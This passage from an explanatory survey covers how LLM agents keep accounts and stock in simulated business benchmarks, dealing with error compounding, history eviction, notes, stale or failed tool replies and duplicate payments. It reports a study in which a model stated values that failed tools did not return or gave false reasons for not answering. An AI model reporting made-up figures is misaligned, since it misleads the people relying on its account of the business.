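Errors can also make further errors more likely, which the formula leaves out. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple bookkeeping task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one or more of the words, and the model had to add those words' values to a running total and report it.

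With one word per turn and no written reasoning, most of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models nearly always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers also checked whether each new total followed from the previous one, even if that one was wrong. Accuracy fell on this measure too, so the models were making new mistakes more and more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

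To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured how well the model did on turn 100. Smaller models did worse than on turn 1 even when all the earlier answers were right, which suggests that the length of the text itself hurt their performance. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but they too got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce likely continuations of a text, since a series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

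Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not mention the earlier answers, so they may have avoided the bad totals by ignoring them.

Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would have made about one error per 10,000 updates. All of these models are more than a year old.

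Asking models to check their own totals did not reliably improve accuracy. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with reasoning barely improved and sometimes made mistakes in the check itself. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, because the task required only the latest total and the next word. A model running a shop this way might no longer see an unpaid bill from an earlier turn.

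Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from more realistic agent tests. They estimate that a third of the failures on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, resembled self-conditioning. But they classified the runs by hand and acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

### Copying figures between tools

Calculation tools do the arithmetic, but the model still has to give them the right numbers. Pai and Xian (2026) tested how well a model does this in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute a text's MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, using tools that did the calculations exactly. The model had to call the tools 196 times in the right order and carry four large numbers from step to step, where one wrong digit would almost always make the final answer wrong.

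At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. On the provider where the model did best, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer (62%) were correct. That would correspond to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs never produced an answer. Some of these were development runs that the researchers had stopped, so the true success rate is probably between 20% (counting all 71 as failures) and 62%.

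The tools never made a mistake. The model miscopied numbers or put them in the wrong order, and it skipped or repeated calls. In seven long runs, it left out the same eight of the 64 rounds. In a shop, this would be like leaving a block of entries out of the accounts.

The model's success rate fell sharply when the program removed its earlier reasoning from the history. Putting the same text back as an ordinary message did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 24 calls. An agent's ability to track figures can therefore depend on how the software around the model stores its reasoning.

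### Leaving the sum to code

A safer method is to keep a list of transactions and have a program add them to the opening balance whenever the agent needs the current figure. For the shop above, that is $500 − $60 + $40 − $4 = $476. The program should store amounts in whole cents, because standard floating-point numbers can't represent $0.10 exactly. The agent doesn't carry a total from one turn to the next, so an earlier wrong total can't affect the new one. If the agent finds a wrong entry, it can correct it and run the sum again, which it couldn't do with only a running total.

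The agent still has to list the transactions, and the compounding formula applies to that step too. Suppose it records each transaction correctly with probability 0.999 and adds it correctly with probability 0.999. The chance of making no errors over 1,000 transactions is about 14%. Using code for the addition raises this to 37%, and any further improvement has to come from recording transactions more accurately.

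*Learning to Remember* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that building the record as events happen helps. Its Ledger-QA test consists of 2 to 500 dated conversations in which a user mentions purchases, followed by questions such as how much the user spent in total. With 500 conversations, a system that searched for the 20 most relevant passages after seeing the question scored about 6%, which is unsurprising because a total can depend on far more than 20 purchases. An agent trained for this test, which updated a structured record after each conversation, scored 25%.

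Training raised the agent's average score across all lengths from 30% to 53%. In a separate test, it added five random amounts correctly only about 25% of the time, both before and after training, so the improvement seems to have come from better records rather than better arithmetic. The agent used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would probably score higher.

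Even 25% is far too low for a shop's accounts, and code can't correct for missing entries. If the agent in the example forgets to list the $4 refund, the program will keep returning $480 until a reconciliation with the bank reveals the omission.

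## What is lost when history is cut, and what notes preserve

An agent can use a list of transactions only while the list is in its context window. Over a year of trading, the tools return far more text than the window can hold, so the program that runs the agent must delete or shorten most of the history. If the program deletes the first three items of the six-item transcript that ended with $476 in the bank, the agent can still see $40 of sales and a $4 refund. It can calculate that its cash rose by $36, but not the balance it started from. If the shop has a balance tool, the agent can look up its current balance with one call. But it may be unable to recover a price that a supplier agreed to by email, or a promise to a customer, unless it saved them elsewhere.

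### How programs cut the history

*E-Commerce Bench*, published in August 2026 by Alibaba's Qwen team and colleagues, describes its eviction procedure in enough detail to follow. The agent starts with ¥100,000 and spends a simulated year running online stores, which involves bargaining with suppliers, setting prices, shipping orders and handling returns. Its history has a budget of 128,000 tokens. The program cuts that history as follows:

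1. It counts the tokens and does nothing until they reach 120,000.
2. It divides the history into groups. A group is one reply in which the model requested tools, plus all the results of those requests.
3. It sets aside the operator's instructions, the first user message and the two newest groups.
4. It deletes the remaining groups, oldest first, until it has freed at least 60,000 tokens or has no more groups to delete.
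5. It sends the model whatever is left.

The program removes whole groups because model providers reject a tool result without its matching request. About fifty groups fill the window, so one eviction usually removes around half of what the agent can see. For Claude Opus 4.7, which finished the year in only 432 turns, that is roughly six or seven weeks of trading.

The agent's instructions state the thresholds, and a counter attached to the tool results shows how full the window is, so the agent can tell when a deletion is near. The program never deletes a reply that contains only text, because such a reply belongs to no group. An agent could use this loophole to keep its accounts in text-only replies, as long as it never sent three in a row, which would end the run.

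Other benchmarks cut the history differently. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent running a simulated startup only its last 20 turns. *MerchantBench* (Shi and colleagues) tests two agent frameworks. The simpler one, ReAct, reminds the model to save anything important when the history reaches 160,000 tokens, then keeps only the latest 30,000. The other, Hermes, uses compaction, and the model that runs the store also writes the summaries.

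Compaction preserves what the model treats as important when it writes the summary. Suppose the can shop's history becomes "Cash is $480, with 40 cans in stock. Cans sell well at $2." This is true, but it leaves out the ten cans that a customer has reserved. The agent can no longer see the original messages, and nothing in the summary suggests that anything is missing, so it may well sell all 40.

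The risk of losing a fact grows with each compaction, because every new summary draws on the one before it. The chances of keeping the fact multiply, as do the chances of updating a running balance correctly. Runs in *E-Commerce Bench* averaged about 17 evictions. If the program had written a summary each time, a fact with a 95% chance of surviving each one would have had a 42% chance of lasting the year, and a fact with a 99% chance would have had an 84% chance. In practice, the odds probably vary more from fact to fact than this calculation assumes. A model that treats the cash balance as important will probably keep it in every summary, but it may leave a small reservation out of the first one.

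### Scratchpads, named values and similarity search

The three kinds of notes in Vending-Bench suit different kinds of information. A scratchpad suits information that needs explanation, such as why the agent dropped a supplier or what it plans to do before Christmas. It works less well for figures that change often. If the agent keeps adding to the scratchpad, old balances pile up next to new ones. If it rewrites the whole text each time, it can accidentally leave out a line.

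In a key-value store, saving "cash = $476" replaces "cash = $440", so the agent finds only one answer when it looks up its cash. This works well for facts with a single current value, such as a supplier's account number or the price of a can. The store keeps no history unless the designer adds one. The agent also has to use the same name every time. If it saves the new balance as "bank balance", the old "cash" entry remains and both look current.

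A vector database converts each saved text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. It converts the agent's query in the same way and returns the closest matches. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the embedding of the query and d is the embedding of a saved text. The result is 1 if q and d point in the same direction.

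Similarity search is useful when the agent doesn't know how it worded a note. A search for "problems with this supplier" can find "the crisps arrived crushed again". But it is a poor way to find the latest balance. "Balance on 3 March: $440" and "Balance on 4 March: $476" mean nearly the same thing, so both are about equally close to "What is my current balance?", and the formula doesn't rank the newer one higher. Suppose the agent has saved its balance every day for a year and the search returns five results. If closeness has nothing to do with the date, the chance that the latest balance is among them is 5 in 365, or 1.4%. Designers can solve this by sorting the entries by date, but then the agent no longer needs similarity search to find the balance.

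How the notes get back into the context window also matters. Some programs insert them every time they call the model, while others leave the agent to fetch them with a tool.

| System | When the program cuts | What stays in the history | Notes | How the agent sees its notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E-Commerce Bench* | At 120,000 tokens | Instructions, first message and newer groups | Up to 20, each with a title | It calls a tool |
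| MerchantBench with ReAct | At 160,000 tokens | Latest 30,000 tokens | One document | It calls a tool |
| MerchantBench with Hermes | At the framework's default | A summary in place of older text | Short facts and saved procedures | The program inserts the facts every turn |
| YC-Bench | After 20 turns | Latest 20 turns | One scratchpad | The program inserts it every turn |

An agent that has to fetch its notes may forget that they exist. In *E-Commerce Bench*, fetching them also takes ten simulated minutes and uses space in the context window, and the program can later remove the fetched text as it does other text. Notes that appear automatically avoid these problems, but a wrong note then appears before every decision until the agent corrects it.

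### Past prices after a year of evictions

*E-Commerce Bench* tested 18 models in 90 year-long runs, five per model. The program cut text from the agents' history 1,495 times in total. The agents used only 2.1% of their tool calls on notes, or about 34 per run. GPT-5.5 made the most, at 135 per run, and Qwen3.5-Plus never used its notes. Checks of the bank balance, the warehouse or the stores made up 14.7% of calls, or about 240 per run.

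That preference is sensible for cash and stock, and the agents lost little time even when they forgot what they had looked up. Of their 2,180 catalogue and supplier searches, 746 repeated an earlier search from the same run. The repeats took 83 simulated minutes per run, out of 219,000 working minutes in the year.

Past purchase prices are harder to recover. The warehouse tool shows what the agent paid for goods it still holds, but no tool lists closed deals, so an agent that wants a price history has to keep one itself. This history helps in bargaining because every supplier has a hidden minimum price for each product, which stays the same all year. If an honest supplier sold a product at a low price in February, its minimum in June is no higher than that price.

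To measure whether agents used this knowledge, the benchmark takes products that an agent bought more than once from the same honest supplier and compares each repeat price with the lowest price the agent had already paid for that product. Any new low counts as an overpayment of zero. The benchmark then shuffles the agent's prices 400 times and calculates the average overpayment across the shuffles. The score is the actual overpayment divided by this average.

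For example, suppose an agent pays ¥110, then ¥120, then ¥130. Its two repeat orders cost ¥10 and ¥20 more than its lowest earlier price, an average of ¥15. The average across all six possible sequences of these prices is ¥8.33, so the agent scores 15 / 8.33, or 1.8. If it had paid ¥130, then ¥120, then ¥110, it would have scored 0.

Sixteen of the 18 models scored above 1, meaning they overpaid more than if their own prices had come in random order. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max-Preview at 0.834 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.918. The median was 1.369. For 15 models, the result was more than two standard deviations worse than the shuffled average. These figures cover 8,647 repeat orders, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the measure assumes that a supplier is equally hard to bargain with each time, while a supplier's opening quote varies and the benchmark did not record those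 quotes.

Forgetting alone doesn't quite explain a score of 1.4. An agent that forgot every price immediately but bargained equally well each time would get prices in no particular order and score about 1. To score 1.4, it has to get worse deals later on. Forgetting could still be the cause if agents bargained prices down while the first deals were in the window and lost that advantage after an eviction. They might also have become less careful for other reasons.

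Sixteen of the 18 models won a smaller share of the available bargaining range in the second half of a run than in the first. The paper gives three possible reasons why bargaining did not improve: eviction deletes the message that contains the price, the agents hardly use their notes, and a model does not learn during a run except by reasoning about its own record. The evaluation does not distinguish between these reasons.

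A comparison of four models suggests that the amount of deleted text matters less than one might expect:

| Model | Turns per run | Text deleted, in full windows | Repeat-price score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,306 | 28 | 1.043 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,628 | nearly 19 | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 432 | about 4 | 1.421 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,017 | about 3.5 | 1.548 |

The two models that lost far more text did better on repeat prices. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-5.5's score comes from only three runs because it went bankrupt early in the other two. But if eviction were the main problem, we would expect the models that lost more text to do worse.

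The evidence on notes is slightly more encouraging. GPT-5.5 used its notes most and scored close to 1, while Qwen3.5-Plus never used them and had the worst score, 1.860. But Qwen3.5-Plus also went bankrupt in four of its five runs, so it may have neglected its notes and scored badly simply because it is a weak model. Claude Opus 4.8 spent the largest share of its calls on notes, 4.7%, and scored 1.309, only a little better than the median.

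The benchmark's market follows fixed rules, so researchers could test this by giving the same model a tool that lists its past deals and changing nothing else. If the model then got better prices on repeat deals, missing price history would be at least part of the problem.

### When the saved belief is false

Notes can also preserve mistakes. Shi and colleagues ran eight models in MerchantBench three times under each framework, for 48 runs in total. Each store could list up to 50 products, and the agent could act every 12 simulated hours. Two errors they found in the agents' memory led to empty product slots, but one lasted much longer than the other.

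The first was the belief, mentioned earlier, that the year would end on day 285. The agent, Qwen3.7-Max, believed this even though its instructions said the store would operate for 365 days and every update included the current date. Within days, the date showed that the belief was wrong.

The second was Claude Opus 4.8's theory that removing weak products would send more customer traffic to the remaining ones. Each product in MerchantBench has its own demand, so removing one doesn't increase demand for the others. The agent's instructions included the warning "Empty shelf slots reduce product exposure," but the store still shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

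To test this theory, the agent would have had to compare sales of the remaining products before and after it removed the others, which its sales tools allowed it to do. Its notes looked careful. Over its three Hermes runs, Claude Opus 4.8 used its memory tool 261 times to keep dated hypotheses and mark them as validated or rejected, but those labels were reliable only when the tests behind them were sound.

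Hermes tells models to save memories as facts, since a model may later treat a saved instruction as an order. That rule would not have helped here, because "Fewer listings concentrate traffic" is worded as a fact, and an agent that believes it will keep removing products without being told to.

On average, stores run with Hermes finished with 53.3% more net assets than those run with ReAct. Better memory may not explain the difference, because ReAct agents also had a memory document and a reminder to use it, and Hermes differed in several ways at once. It wrote summaries automatically and gave agents tools for running code, planning, searching old sessions and saving procedures. Its general instructions were also much longer, and told the model to keep working and check its results.

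Code tools alone can't explain the difference in earnings, because GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Plus never used them and still earned about 64% and 42% more with Hermes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the code calls, gained about 29%. Researchers would have to remove the summaries, notes, planning and longer instructions one at a time to separate their effects.

Chance may also have played a part. Qwen3.7-Max gained the most, 187.8%, but its three Hermes runs varied widely. Without that model, the average gain falls to about 36%. Kimi K2.6 did 4.1% worse with Hermes. Claude Opus 4.8, despite its careful notes, gained only 11.5%, the smallest gain among the seven models that improved. Even the best combination of model and framework ended with 27.3% of the net assets that human participants achieved.

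### Does writing more notes help?

YC-Bench gives agents a stronger reason to take notes. The agent starts with $200,000, assigns eight employees to contracts and has to pay them every month. About a third of the clients are unreliable. After the agent accepts a contract from one of them, the amount of work at least triples, and the company almost always misses the deadline. The failures that reveal an unreliable client soon drop out of the 20-turn history, so an agent that doesn't write down the client's name may well accept another contract from it.

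He and colleagues tested 12 models three times each and call scratchpad use the "strongest predictor of success". They don't report a correlation, but they rank the models by final funds and state how often each one wrote to its scratchpad. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.66, where 1 would mean identical order. The rank correlation with final funds is about 0.57 for the number of commands per turn and about 0.32 for how often agents inspected contracts before accepting them.

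The claim holds for the published measures, but 12 models are too few to say that writing notes predicts success better than doing more each turn. Much of the correlation comes from the three best models, and without them it falls to about 0.33. A more capable model may both write more notes and run the company better, without one causing the other.

Frequent notes do not guarantee good decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote its scratchpad about 34 times per run and had usually identified the unreliable clients by turn 25. It earned the most, finishing with $1.27 million on average, but it once accepted a contract from a client on its own blacklist. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about two notes per run and accepted contracts from unreliable clients without learning from them. It still finished with $394,000 because it completed enough other work to cover the losses.

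Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes more often than any model except GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, yet it averaged only $103,000 and went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run, it wrote on turn 7 that it should take on one task at a time, then accepted four on turn 8, even though the rule was still in its context window.

Sonnet also stopped updating its scratchpad, which still listed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt. The outdated figure may not have caused the bankruptcy, because every turn began with a report of the company's actual funds, and He and colleagues don't show that Sonnet relied on its notes instead.

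An agent with no notes in its scratchpad could still have identified the unreliable clients by checking their history before accepting a contract. One command listed each client's past successes and failures, and another returned every financial transaction. Notes still have an advantage because they appear on every turn and can include the conclusion that the agent drew from those figures.

He and colleagues also tested four of the models with longer histories, keeping 20, 30, 40 or 50 turns. Three did best with 30 turns, and GPT-5.4 did best with 20. With 30 turns instead of the usual 20, GPT-5.4 Mini finished with 123% more money and Gemini 3 Flash with 27% more. All four did worse when the history was longer than their best length, much as GPT-4o mini did with larger windows in Vending-Bench.

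The exact percentages are uncertain because each setting had only three runs, especially for GPT-5.4 Mini, which went bankrupt in two of its three runs at the usual history length. But the cause of GPT-5.4's drop was clear. With the longer history of 30 turns, it issued fewer commands per turn and never learned to accept a contract, assign staff and start work in one turn, which cut the rate at which it got through tasks by more than 60%.

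## Reading stock and orders from databases and tool outputs

An agent that has lost a figure from its context window can often look it up again in the shop's database. The agent chooses a query, reads the reply and turns it into a plan, which someone may carry out hours later. Even if every entry in the database is correct, the agent may ask for the wrong figure, mistake part of a list for the whole, or act after the stock has changed.

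AutoVend is useful for studying these mistakes because the agent gets a correct report every morning and can query correct records whenever it likes.

### The morning report and the database

In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues give the agent ¥40,000, an empty warehouse and a catalogue of 1,372 products. The 20 vending machines stand at worksites, campuses, homes, offices and commercial sites such as hotels. The agent pays for each order at once, and the goods normally reach the warehouse three days later. Staff then carry them to the machines, which costs ¥35 per machine per day, however much work they do there.

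The morning report covers cash, recent profit, total units in the warehouse, and goods in transit with their arrival dates and any delays. For each machine, it gives total units on the shelves, recent sales, expired stock and the days since the last visit. It does not break the stock down by product, so the agent has to get those figures with one of several query tools or write its own query in SQL, the standard database language. The SQL tool is read-only, so a badly written query can't damage the records.

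Like notes that appear automatically, a daily report can't be forgotten, but it takes up space in the context window. A full stock list could run to 1,372 lines for the warehouse alone. Sending only totals is therefore reasonable, but the agent then has to notice when a total isn't enough.

The query tools also limit how much they return at once. The warehouse tool lists at most 50 products per page, so the whole catalogue would take 28 pages. If each machine held 40 products, listing the contents of all 20 machines would take 800 rows, over the SQL tool's limit of 500. The agent can stay within both limits by having the database compute totals or by querying only the products it plans to move.

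### Totals and usable stock

Suppose the warehouse holds 60 cans of one drink, 12 of them expired, and another 40 are on the way. The agent can put 48 cans into machines today. If it sends out all 60, customers may buy the expired ones, and AutoVend charges a ¥1,000 fine for each expired unit sold. When the agent decides whether to order more, it should use its inventory position, which is 88 plus any unexpired cans already in the machines.

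A restocking plan works only if there is enough of every product in it:

Σₘ rₘₖ ≤ aₖ for every product k

Here rₘₖ is the number of units of product k that the plan sends to machine m, and aₖ is the usable warehouse stock of that product. Comparing only total units across all products is a much weaker test. For example, a warehouse with 90 teas and 10 colas holds 100 units, but it can't supply four machines with five colas each. Checking each machine separately also misses the shortage, because the warehouse has enough colas for any one of them.

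### What agents did with correct records

Shi and colleagues ran five models three times each. They compared the models with a rule-based stock-control program that estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, allows for stock already on order and refills the machines weekly.

| Operator | Net assets (¥ thousand, ± standard deviation) | Tool calls per run | Average shelf space filled | Product-range score |
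|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.35 ± 34.09 | 3,950 | 89% | 0.992 |
| Rule-based controller | 210.97 | 1,624 | 65% | 1.034 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.43 ± 16.70 | 670 | 61% | 0.817 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.92 ± 27.20 | 2,118 | 82% | 0.622 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.04 ± 11.33 | 1,013 | 32% | 0.500 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.52 ± 41.75 | 517 | 42% | 0.661 |

All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the controller, and none of the other 12 runs did. The controller used only information that the agents could also see, so missing data doesn't explain why the other four models did worse. All five models scored below the controller on product range, a score that compares the expected profit from the chosen products with that of a reference selection. Choosing products is largely a matter of judgement, so misread data may not explain most of the gap either.

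The empty machines are better evidence that agents left correct information unused. Claude Sonnet 5.5's machines stood completely empty on 25% of machine-days, although its warehouse held products for them and the report listed each machine's stock every morning. DeepSeek's machines were empty on only 1.67% of machine-days, which matches the three days out of 180 that a first order takes to arrive. Claude may have been trying to save on visits, but it earned nothing from its machines while they were empty.

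Kimi K3 made about three tool calls a day, including the one that ends the day, which left few for looking things up. In one run, the agent saw that the warehouse held 4,701 units and drew up 49 allocations for seven sites. The simulator rejected all 49 because the warehouse was short of the specific products requested. An order was still in transit, so the agent ended the day and waited for it. Rejected allocations don't incur a visit fee, but the agent lost a day's restocking and any sales it would have brought.

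In another run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, though some of them sold nothing in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units of one of the products when the agent ordered 80 more. At ¥0.03 per unit per day, storing the 2,158 units cost about ¥65 a day, nearly as much as the ¥80 daily fee for the whole network. The last 80 units added little to the much larger loss from not checking earlier, because unexpired stock counts towards net assets at cost and storing them cost only about ¥20 by the end of the run.

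GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an impossible request without changing whatever routine produced it. On day 163, it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had three units left. After the simulator rejected the allocations, the agent sent the three units to one machine. On day 168, it requested the same four impossible allocations and repaired them in the same way.

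In one of the DeepSeek runs, the agent sent staff to a campus machine on two consecutive days, the second time to add four units. The machine had earned ¥5.14 in gross profit between the visits, and the second visit cost ¥35. A more accurate stock count would not have made that visit worthwhile.

Shi and colleagues' cases show that an agent with access to correct records may not consult them, or may not use what it learns in its next plan. The cases are illustrations and don't establish how common such failures are or how much they cost. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of long-term memory. In the hardest tasks, the system retrieved the correct latest value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times.

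### Lists that look complete

Accurate query results can still mislead an agent that assumes they are complete. In *WorkBench*, a set of 690 simulated office tasks, many search tools return at most five results, a limit stated in their descriptions. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, describe a model that received five calendar events and answered as if there were no others. Such mistakes have become rarer, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, now completes 98% of the tasks, though it may have seen some of them in training. Agents would avoid most of the remaining mistakes if they assumed there may be more results whenever a search returns the maximum number.

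An independent count also helps. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) describes an agent that had to add up the three most expensive items in a shopping cart. It scrolled through only part of the cart and answered 2,657 instead of 13,186. It succeeded on its third attempt, with instructions to keep scrolling until it had seen all 20 items. It is safer not to count long lists of orders by hand. An agent in *EnvHarness* (2026) lost track while counting orders across several pages, and the suggested remedy was to filter by date and status first.

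But agents don't always act on a count that contradicts what they see. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling a customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name, and varied how much the search revealed about the second one.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents acted | Three newest models acted |
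|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, opened the second record whenever they saw a count of two, and then didn't act. This was correct because the request didn't make clear which reservation the customer meant. When nothing pointed to a second record, they went ahead almost every time, so even better models need the tool to indicate that another record exists.

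The same problem can lead an agent to change the wrong customer's account. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail test. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When agents also had to match the street address, they completed about as many tasks as they had without the second customer, provided the user knew the address and gave it truthfully.

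### Empty, damaged and contradictory replies

An empty reply to a stock query can mean that the product is out of stock, that the agent mistyped the product code, or that the query failed. If the agent treats every empty reply as zero stock, it may reorder goods the shop still has.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model reports such failures. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values, such as a product's stock level or an account balance, and made the tool return an unusable reply every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value that the tool's reply didn't support or gave a false reason for not answering. The table shows the results for a typical business prompt, with 86 questions for each type of failure.

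| Type of failure | Status in the reply | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error or timeout | error | 0% |

The model reported every failure honestly when the status was "error". The dishonesty rate for redacted values probably overstates the danger to a shop, because it includes cases where the model repeated the placeholder as if it were the answer, and nobody would mistake "[REDACTED]" for a stock level. An old figure presented as current is harder to spot.

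Adding an instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every reply in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly, and the test doesn't show how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. Gemini 2.5 Flash is also an old model, and three other small or open models had the same weakness.

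This matters for sub-agents too, like the one that filled the machine in Vending-Bench. If a sub-agent queries the warehouse and reports "40 in stock", the main agent can't tell whether the tool returned a current figure, an old one or nothing. The main agent can check if the sub-agent passes on the tool's original reply, with its status and date.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists faults that look like success, including tools that return an old snapshot as if it were current and tools that report success without changing anything. If an agent trusts a false report that its order was placed, it will wait for goods that nobody has sent. If it sees no change and orders again, it may end up with two orders.

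Models handle damaged tool outputs worse than most other tool problems. In Zheng, Wu and Chang's *ToolRobustBench* (2026), seven models solved 98% of tasks under normal conditions but only 46% when the researchers altered the tool's output. Success fell to 14% when the researchers removed part of the evidence. A human checker could recover at least part of the answer in only 68% of a sample of those tasks, so some had become impossible. The test also required the original answer, so a model that sensibly declined to guess got no credit. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the models made up answers to the tasks they failed.

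When sources conflict, the agent also has to work out which one to believe. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models tasks that had faulty tools but could still be solved. On average, the models solved 32% of the tasks in which sources conflicted or were incomplete. Going with the majority of sources is unreliable because two of them may have copied the same outdated figure. An agent running a shop should find out which database is the system of record for the figure and when each source last updated it.

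The study also found, on 200 tasks with five models, that ten extra rounds after a failed attempt raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while telling the model what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. This is good evidence that informative error messages help, but the researchers gave the hint only after they knew the model had failed, whereas a shop's software would have to detect the fault itself.

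### When a correct figure gets old

Stock can change between an agent's check and the action that relies on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines this interval, which security researchers call the gap between time of check and time of use. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that the model's reasoning widens the gap, sometimes by many seconds. AutoVend largely avoids the problem because its customers buy only after the agent ends the day, but in a real shop someone can take the last can while the model is deciding where to send it.

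Over longer periods, the agent has to judge whether an earlier reply is still good enough to use. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 3,016 cases in which people clearly agreed whether the agent should query again or answer from what it had. They averaged each model's rates of agreement with people on the two types of case, so guessing would give 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% even with a timestamp on every message.

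Timestamps made most models query more often, even when people thought a new query was unnecessary. The models also queried more as conversations got longer, so they may have been using the number of messages as a rough measure of the data's age. A general reminder that time was passing had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped some reasoning models, and further training helped the small open models that received it. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

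Shops should put a timestamp on every figure so that the agent and its software can check how old it is. But the software shouldn't leave it entirely to the model to decide whether a figure is too old to use. It can set a maximum age for each kind of fact, perhaps a few minutes for stock and a month for a supplier's address, and rerun the query when a figure is older than that.

### Checks before acting

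For a restocking plan like Kimi K3's, a short program could do the following:

1. Read the current warehouse stock of every product in the plan.
2. Subtract expired and promised units.
3. Add up the requests for each product across all machines.
4. Reduce any request that exceeds the usable stock or the space in the machine.
5. Send the plan and record which parts the warehouse system accepted.

This check would have caught the 49 impossible allocations before the agent submitted them. A similar check before each purchase, comparing stock on hand and on order with recent sales, would have flagged the 80 extra units. The purchase check should warn the agent rather than block the order, because a product may have sold nothing only because it never reached a shelf.

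Stock can still change between the agent's check and its action, so the warehouse system should check again as it carries out the request. AutoVend's tools do this for each item, accepting the parts of a plan that are possible and rejecting the rest. Ideally, a rejection would also include the current quantity, for example "requested 4, available 3, next delivery tomorrow". If the message is only "insufficient stock", the agent has to guess whether to send less, wait or order more.

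GLM-5.3-Flash's repeated mistake suggests that clear error messages aren't enough to stop an agent from drafting the same plan again a few days later. A saved note might be out of date or go unread, so it is safer to run the check automatically before every plan. Shi and colleagues propose testing both explicit checks of the current state and lasting changes to an agent's routine, but haven't yet measured how much either improves results.

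## Recording each transaction exactly once

An agent can safely repeat a failed query, because looking up a figure changes nothing. Repeating a payment that appears to have failed is riskier, because the first attempt may have gone through.

Suppose the can shop has $500 and owes a supplier $60. The agent sends the bank a payment request, and 30 seconds later the program reports a timeout. Either the request never reached the bank, or the bank paid and its reply was lost. The agent enters one $60 payment in the ledger and has to decide whether to send the request again.

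| Outcome | How it comes about | Cash in the bank | Cash in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid once | The bank paid and the agent left it there, or the request got lost and the agent sent it again | $440 | $440 |
| Paid twice | The bank paid and the agent sent it again | $380 | $440 |
| Recorded but not paid | The request got lost and the agent left it there | $500 | $440 |

The ledger balance is the same in all three cases, so the agent can't tell from its own books which one happened. If it paid twice, it has $60 less than the ledger shows. If it never paid, it has $60 more, but it is also waiting for cans that the supplier may never send.

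### What a check can settle

After a write, the agent should read back, which means querying the system of record to see whether the write took effect. For a payment, it should look for the payment itself and not only at the balance. If an account holds $500 and a customer's $60 comes in just as the bank pays a supplier $60, the balance will still be $500.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work, and injected faults such as timeouts. When a service had carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

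Checking failed when the request was still on its way. In the example, the agent might send the payment at 10:00, find no trace of it at 10:01 and send it again. At 10:02 the first payment also goes through, and the balance drops to $380. The same six models duplicated the action in 56% of such runs, though GPT-6 Astra did so in 25%.

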